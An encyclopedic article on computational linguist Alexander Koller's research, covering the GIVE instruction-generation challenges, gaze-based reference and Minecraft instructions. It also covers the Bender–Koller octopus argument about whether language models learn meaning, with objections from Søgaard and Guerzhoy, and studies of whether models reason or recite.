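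The absolute scores were less consistent. One program had a success rate of 95% in the laboratory and 76% on the web, even without counting cancelled games. Laboratory participants generally knew English better, which explains part of the gap. Web players who failed also tended to skip the questionnaire. Only 16% of those who cancelled rated the program's overall quality, compared with 93% of those who succeeded. Because the few who cancelled and still rated it gave lower ratings, the average web ratings were too high. The comparison supports using web data to rank programs, but not to predict how often a program would succeed with a different group of people.

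The first challenge was also easier than the organisers had intended, because a program could do well with instructions such as "move three steps forward". For the second challenge, Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues let players move and turn freely, which made "three steps" meaningless, and designed more complex worlds (*Report on the Second NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments*, 2010). Success rates fell further than they had expected. The best program, from the French institute INRIA in Nancy, reached 47%, and Saarland University's entry reached 40%. The three most successful programs also used the fewest words per instruction.

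The organisers kept the same task for the next round so that teams could learn from their mistakes. Average success rose from 29% to 57%, according to *Report on the Second Second Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* (Striegnitz, Denis and colleagues, 2011). The worlds were new but designed to be about as complex, so the programs had probably improved. Two different styles worked almost equally well. A program from Córdoba, Argentina, gave well-timed instructions at a moderate pace and had a 70% success rate, while one from the LORIA laboratory in Nancy sent short instructions very quickly and had 68%. Players took 341 seconds to finish with the LORIA program, compared with 538 with the Córdoba one.

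Koller and Konstantina Garoufi entered two programs from Potsdam. One combined planning with a model that had learned from human instructions which referring expressions people understand easily, and the other was a baseline. Players found the trophy 66% of the time with the first program and 65% of the time with the baseline, although they rated the first somewhat higher.

### Following the listener's gaze

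A GIVE program could infer a misunderstanding only from a player's movements and button presses. Eye tracking can reveal one earlier, because people tend to look at the object they believe a speaker means. In *Enhancing Referential Success by Tracking Hearer Gaze* (2012), Koller, Garoufi and colleagues built a system that referred to an object, monitored where the listener looked, and then confirmed a correct interpretation or warned of a mistake. Listeners identified the intended object more successfully and were less confused with this system than with the baseline systems.

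The paper won a best paper award at SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue research. In 2015, Garoufi, Maria Staudte, Koller and Matthew Crocker published a follow-up journal article on using listener gaze in changing virtual environments. Koller also worked with others on predicting which object a listener thinks an expression refers to, first from general behaviour in 2013 and then with gaze in 2015, according to Saarland University's publication list.

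### Building instructions in Minecraft

Koller's group later used Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. Building instructions, unlike those in GIVE, also have to mention objects that do not exist yet, which usually requires an indefinite phrase such as "a wall" instead of "the wall". In 2019, Arne Köhn and Koller published a paper on generating such phrases.

In 2020, Köhn, Koller, Hoffmann and others studied instructions at different levels of abstraction. A program can tell someone to build a wall, or it can describe the wall block by block. This is a version of the problem that Koller and Petrick had described for GIVE, where a program has to decide which steps of a plan to merge and which to spell out. The group also released MC-Saar-Instruct, a platform for testing programs that give instructions in Minecraft.

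### Dialogue with language models

In both GIVE and the gaze experiments, the program gave instructions and the person carried them out. Koller's recent work is more often about conversations in which both sides contribute. His group had already presented its dialogue toolkit DialogOS in 2018, emphasizing that it was easy to use and extend.

In 2024 Isidora Jeknić, David Schlangen and Koller introduced an online game in which two players place objects in a two-dimensional scene. The players must agree on the final arrangement and have no fixed roles, whereas dialogue games usually assign different roles, such as instructor and follower. Human players divided the work in many ways, and pairs who shared it more evenly did better. The researchers also tested an agent based on a large language model, and it had difficulty with the game.

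Jeknić, Alex Duchnowski and Koller made the task harder in 2025 with a two-player version of the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. Their agent combined a prompted language model with symbolic components that stored information, tracked the state of the game and helped solve the problem. When two copies of the best agent played together, they found an optimal solution in 45% of games. The agent also worked successfully with human partners and on unfamiliar maps. Because the symbolic components helped, the 45% does not measure what the language model could do alone.

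Koller also co-wrote a study with Nicholas Tomlin, Alane Suhr and others on language use in a collaborative situated game. Saarland University lists the study for 2026 as under review.

People in conversation tend to adopt each other's way of speaking, including their sentence structures. In 2025 Florian Kandra, Vera Demberg and Koller tested whether language models do the same. They collected conversations between pairs of models and found that the two models' syntactic choices became more alike as a conversation went on. The researchers described this as adaptation in "at least a rudimentary way". Because both speakers were language models, the experiment does not show whether a model adapts to a human in the same way.

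## His position on what language models understand

Before Koller built dialogue agents on large language models, he argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. He and Bender made this case in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), a position paper on natural language understanding (NLU). Researchers were then describing Google's 2018 language model BERT as if it understood language, because it did well on comprehension tests. Bender and Koller agreed that these successes were exciting but rejected the description. They argued that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn ...".

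### The octopus argument

They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the tongue, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. In the slides of their ACL talk, included in the University of Washington's *Neural language models*, they write this relation as M ⊆ E × I. E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, so each pair in M links an expression to something a speaker wants to convey with it. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it in a given context. If a guest says "It's cold in here", the host has to work out whether the guest wants the window closed. They also define a relation C ⊆ E × S, which links expressions to their standing meanings, the part of meaning that stays the same across uses.

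A learner trained only on text can discover which expressions tend to occur together, but it has no examples of an expression paired with an intent. Bender and Koller illustrate this gap with the programming language Java. Suppose a model of any type trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but gets no information about what the programs do when they run. Someone then gives it a program and asks for the result of running it. Bender and Koller's point is that this test is unfair because nothing in the training data connects the code to what it tells a computer to do.

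In the octopus thought experiment, two people, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is very good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable, but it cannot see the islands. Once it can predict B's replies, it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. When A describes how she built a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea! Great job!", which would suit almost any news. Then a bear chases A, who has only a stick and asks what to do. A useful answer requires knowing what bears and sticks are, but the octopus knows only which words tend to follow others.

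Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus never learned meaning, and that its earlier replies made sense to A because A actively interpreted them. They add that children do not learn language from form alone either. Hearing a language on television or radio is not enough, and children learn words faster when they and an adult are paying attention to the same thing and both know it.

They used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, to see how a real model would reply to A. One reply was "The bear is chasing me!" and another was "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears and can discuss how to improve a catapult. But they were trained on a lot of text about both, whereas the octopus had only the islanders' messages.

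People often overlook the limits of this argument. Bender and Koller call language models "undoubtedly useful" and accept that they learn about language structure, including similarities between words and something like syntax. They also do not claim that no machine could learn meaning. They recommend building datasets that connect language to the world or to interaction, because a model trained on these would not have to learn from form alone. They consider this connection essential. In another of their examples, a system has English text and a large collection of photos but nothing linking the two, so they do not expect it to answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

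The argument therefore applies only partly to most leading models of 2026. Their developers also train them on captioned images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. A model that runs programs during training gets the information missing from the Java example. The 2020 argument does not settle how much such training can help a model understand ordinary language.

### Objections and replies

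Anders Søgaard, a professor of computer science and philosophy in Copenhagen, objects to the definition of meaning and to the claim that text cannot supply it. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), he distinguishes inferential semantics, the relations between expressions, from referential semantics, the relation between words and the world. Knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle is part of inferential semantics. He argues that language models must learn such relations because they are too small to memorise all their training text. They therefore have to guess missing words, and good guesses depend on how concepts are related.

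Søgaard places Bender and Koller among those who find only syntax in language models, but suspects that people in this camp would, if pressed, accept that the models also learn inferential semantics, or how expressions relate to each other. These relations still would not count as meaning by Bender and Koller's definition because they connect expressions only to each other, so this part of the dispute is largely about how to use the word "meaning".

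The disagreement about reference is more substantial. People use language to talk about a shared world, so patterns in text partly reflect how that world is organised. A language model represents each word as a point in a space, where words used in similar ways lie close together. An image model represents pictures in a similar way. If the two spaces have nearly the same shape, a program could align them and match words to kinds of pictures without labelled examples. The shape has to be irregular, because points spaced evenly on a sphere could be aligned in many ways. Søgaard cites programs that have extracted bilingual dictionaries from texts in two languages without being given any translations. He argues that this would have been impossible if models learned only syntax or inferential semantics.

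He has also tested the idea with BERT and an image model. He used a few matching pairs of images and words to compute a mapping between the two models' spaces, then tried it on other images, with 79,059 words to choose from. The correct word was among the 100 closest in 68% of cases, and larger language models did better.

This is evidence that text carries information about reference, so "a priori" is too strong. Whether text carries enough of it is an empirical question. But the matched pairs in the experiment link form to the world, which is what the octopus lacks, and the bilingual dictionaries connect one body of text to another. Bender and Koller can also reply that a perfect mapping from words to pictures would yield at most standing meanings, not what a speaker wants on a particular occasion. Søgaard defines semantic understanding in terms of texts in their linguistic context and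 leaves out the situation around them, so he is defending a weaker kind of understanding than the one they deny.

Other philosophers think a model's words may refer to things because of the model's history. A person's name refers to that person because a chain of speakers links it back to the naming, and a model's words might inherit reference in the same way from the people who wrote its training text. Some of these philosophers grant reference only to chatbots, because they learn from human feedback. Søgaard finds this absurd because a model that feedback happened to leave unchanged would then understand, while an identical model that had received no feedback would not. He thinks both internal structure and external history contribute. For Bender and Koller, a suitable history would not be enough, since the octopus's words could inherit reference from the islanders and the octopus still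 could not help against the bear.

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches the octopus paper to undergraduates in Toronto, questions its inference that the octopus will eventually fail because it learned to predict messages without learning what they mean. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), he compares the octopus to early astronomers, who predicted what they observed without knowing what caused it. Many theories fitted their data, and Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that explain the same facts, helped them choose. The octopus could likewise consider possible worlds above the sea and settle on the simplest one that explains the messages. Understanding the messages would then be the simplest way to predict them well.

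As evidence, Guerzhoy cites arithmetic, which Bender and Koller had predicted a pure language model could not learn. Other researchers have since taught small Transformers to add. Guerzhoy concludes only that such learning may be possible and that nobody has given a clear reason why it should not be.

The comparison with astronomy favours the octopus somewhat, because astronomers could see the planets, while the octopus receives only messages about things it has never seen. Addition is also an unusually easy case, because someone who knows how all the numbers relate to each other knows most of what there is to know about them, which is not true of coconuts. Still, the prediction about addition was one of the few concrete ones in the argument, and it failed. The claim that text lacks something is better supported than any forecast of what a model trained only on text will be unable to do.

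### Koller's statements since 2020

The octopus paper implies that a language model will sooner or later fail the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it. Koller himself qualified this forecast early on, putting it in more relative terms in the interview *Climbing the Hill of Computational Semantics* (2021). He also described asking GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, who had won the 2022 World Series, which had not yet taken place. It named the New York Yankees. This exposes a real weakness in knowing the date rather than in understanding the words.

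On a later Saarland University profile page, he summarises the paper without that qualification, writing that even the most powerful model "will eventually lose the Turing Test if it is trained only on text". He also writes that neural models have made the study of grammar formalisms, once a large part of his work, less relevant.

He was less certain in "Untrustworthy and still revolutionary", a 2024 talk at LUHME, a workshop on language understanding. He was sure that language models were revolutionising his field, but unsure whether this was a good thing, whether models would ever reliably tell truth from falsehood, whether older kinds of model still had a place, and how to do good science now. These questions did not include whether models learn meaning from form. He had no definitive answers to them and described himself as "personally torn" on many.

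Søgaard gave a talk at the same workshop titled "Why Most Are Wrong About LLM Understanding". He described a common fallacy of arguing that language models cannot do one thing because their designers trained them to do another. The octopus argument largely avoids this fallacy because it is based on what the training data contain, not on the task of predicting words, and because Bender and Koller allow for any type of model.

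In the abstract for his June 2025 talk in Nancy, in the Université de Lorraine's *Colloquium du Loria* (2025), Koller asked how far language models already fulfil their promise of letting people without special training solve complex problems by computer. A conventional planner needs an expert to write its input, while a language model accepts ordinary language. He also asked whether models "reason" or only "recite" by adapting solutions they have seen in training. IWCS's *Conference Program* (2025) lists a talk with the same title in September, at a conference on computational semantics.

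He returned to the subject of understanding in a lecture for the University of Potsdam's summer 2026 series. In *LLMs for language and reasoning*, Koller (2026) praises the text and program code that models write and the unprecedented amount of knowledge they seem to hold, but calls this knowledge "faulty and inconsistent". He promises to argue that the way language models are trained "cannot, in principle, lead to human-level language understanding", and then to discuss how well they reason.

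Unlike the 2020 claim that there is "no way to learn meaning" from form alone, this one allows for a kind of understanding below "human-level". But it also covers language model training in general, not only training on form. Since that training now includes images, human feedback and running code, the octopus thought experiment alone cannot support the claim. Koller would also need to argue that these sources are insufficient, and the abstract mentions arguments without stating them.

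His views are also separate from Bender's. Koller did not co-write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two others that made "stochastic parrot" a common label for language models. In 2023 he and eleven co-authors published a paper questioning what "superhuman" scores on language-understanding benchmarks mean. According to Saarland University, it won an Outstanding Paper award at the ACL conference. No title on his publication list from 2013 to 2026 is about AI risk, alignment or regulation.

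### Reasoning or reciting

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, tested whether models reason or recite by giving them the same problems in different words. They chose three optimization problems for which no known method is fast in every case: graph colouring, the knapsack problem and the Traveling Salesman problem. Graph colouring means colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two connected points match. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

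Each problem appeared in its textbook form and in three everyday stories. In one story, someone wants to hold as few birthday parties as possible without inviting a former couple to the same one. This is graph colouring, with friends as the points and past relationships as the connections. The researchers also reversed the rules, for example by forbidding two *unconnected* points to have the same colour, and adjusted the data so that each reversed problem was exactly as hard as the original. A model that reasons should do about equally well on every version.

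They gave the problems to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The table shows how often two of these models found the best possible solution in the main set of 150 examples per problem.

| Model and method | Problem | Textbook | Everyday stories (average) | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | Graph colouring | 60% | 55% | 1% |
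| | Knapsack | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| | Traveling Salesman | 37% | 28% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, writing code for a solver | Graph colouring | 56% | 12% | 15% |
| | Knapsack | 89% | 82% | 89% |
| | Traveling Salesman | 86% | 49% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Graph colouring | 100% | 97% | 38% |
| | Knapsack | 63% | 62% | 67% |
| | Traveling Salesman | 35% | 23% | 28% |

When GPT-4o wrote code, it only had to translate the problem, and a conventional solver did the calculation. Koller's research training group studies this kind of combination. Using a solver helped greatly with two of the problems, but the wording still affected the results. Simple rules of thumb were also hard to beat. Packing the items with the highest value for their weight first solved 75% of the knapsack problems, more than either model managed without a solver.

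Failure to notice the changed rule does not fully explain GPT-4o's sharp drop in accuracy on reversed graph colouring. Across the three problems, only 10% of its wrong step-by-step answers to reversed versions would have been right for the original. Telling the models which textbook problem a task resembled usually did not eliminate the gap in performance.

Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that standard models such as GPT-4o often seem to recite when they appear to reason. The evidence for this is good in graph colouring but mixed elsewhere. On a harder set of knapsack problems, GPT-4o, working step by step, solved 39% of the reversed versions and only 15% of the textbook ones. DeepSeek-R1 often failed for a different reason. The researchers read 100 of its failed attempts made without a solver, and in 93 it had reached its length limit before settling on an answer. They did not test people,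 who might also find some wordings harder than others.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues studied a different limit, the number of facts a model can combine without writing down any steps. Koller was one of the two senior authors. The team trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The models then had to answer new questions that combined two, three or four facts. "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", for example, combines two.

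In the larger of their two artificial worlds, with 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 training questions were enough for 99.9% accuracy on two-fact questions. Training on the same number of three- or four-fact questions gave less than 3% accuracy on questions of the same type. Reaching 95% on three-fact questions took 200,000 training questions, and reaching 100% on four-fact questions took two million. The number of possible questions grows even faster with each added fact, so these training sets contain half, a quarter and an eighth of all possible two-, three- and four-fact questions, respectively.

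Questions that combine more facts require more training data, mainly because there are more ways to combine the relations. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions sufficed for four facts too. They found that the trained model worked out the intermediate people one after another, in successively deeper layers. They also proved a lower bound suggesting that longer chains need deeper networks. Starting with easy questions and moving on to harder ones reduced the amount of data needed, but it still grew with the number of facts. The result applies to answers that a model gives at once, and current models can avoid much of the problem by writing out intermediate steps.

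Planning requires a similar chain, because each action changes the situation for the next one. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), which Koller wrote with Yash Sarrof, Michael Hahn and others, is about checking a finished plan rather than finding one. The researchers proved results about which classes of planning problem allow Transformers to generalise, and ran experiments on models they trained in three artificial domains: Colors, Grippers Heavy and Lightsout. Koller supervised the experiments. Like the multi-hop study, this work examines what the Transformer architecture can learn, not how well a particular commercial model performs.

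By late 2026, the leading models could do far more than those in the 2025 studies. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November, OpenAI had also released an AI-generated proof that settles how fast large matrices can be multiplied, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

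Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models cannot have recited the solutions. That answers Koller's 2025 question for at least some models and some problems, though a model that can prove a new theorem might still fail at an everyday problem phrased in unfamiliar words. His claim about understanding is separate, because Lean checks a proof by applying formal rules to symbols, regardless of what anyone meant by them. The octopus could in principle pass such a test and still not know what A wanted when she asked about the stick.
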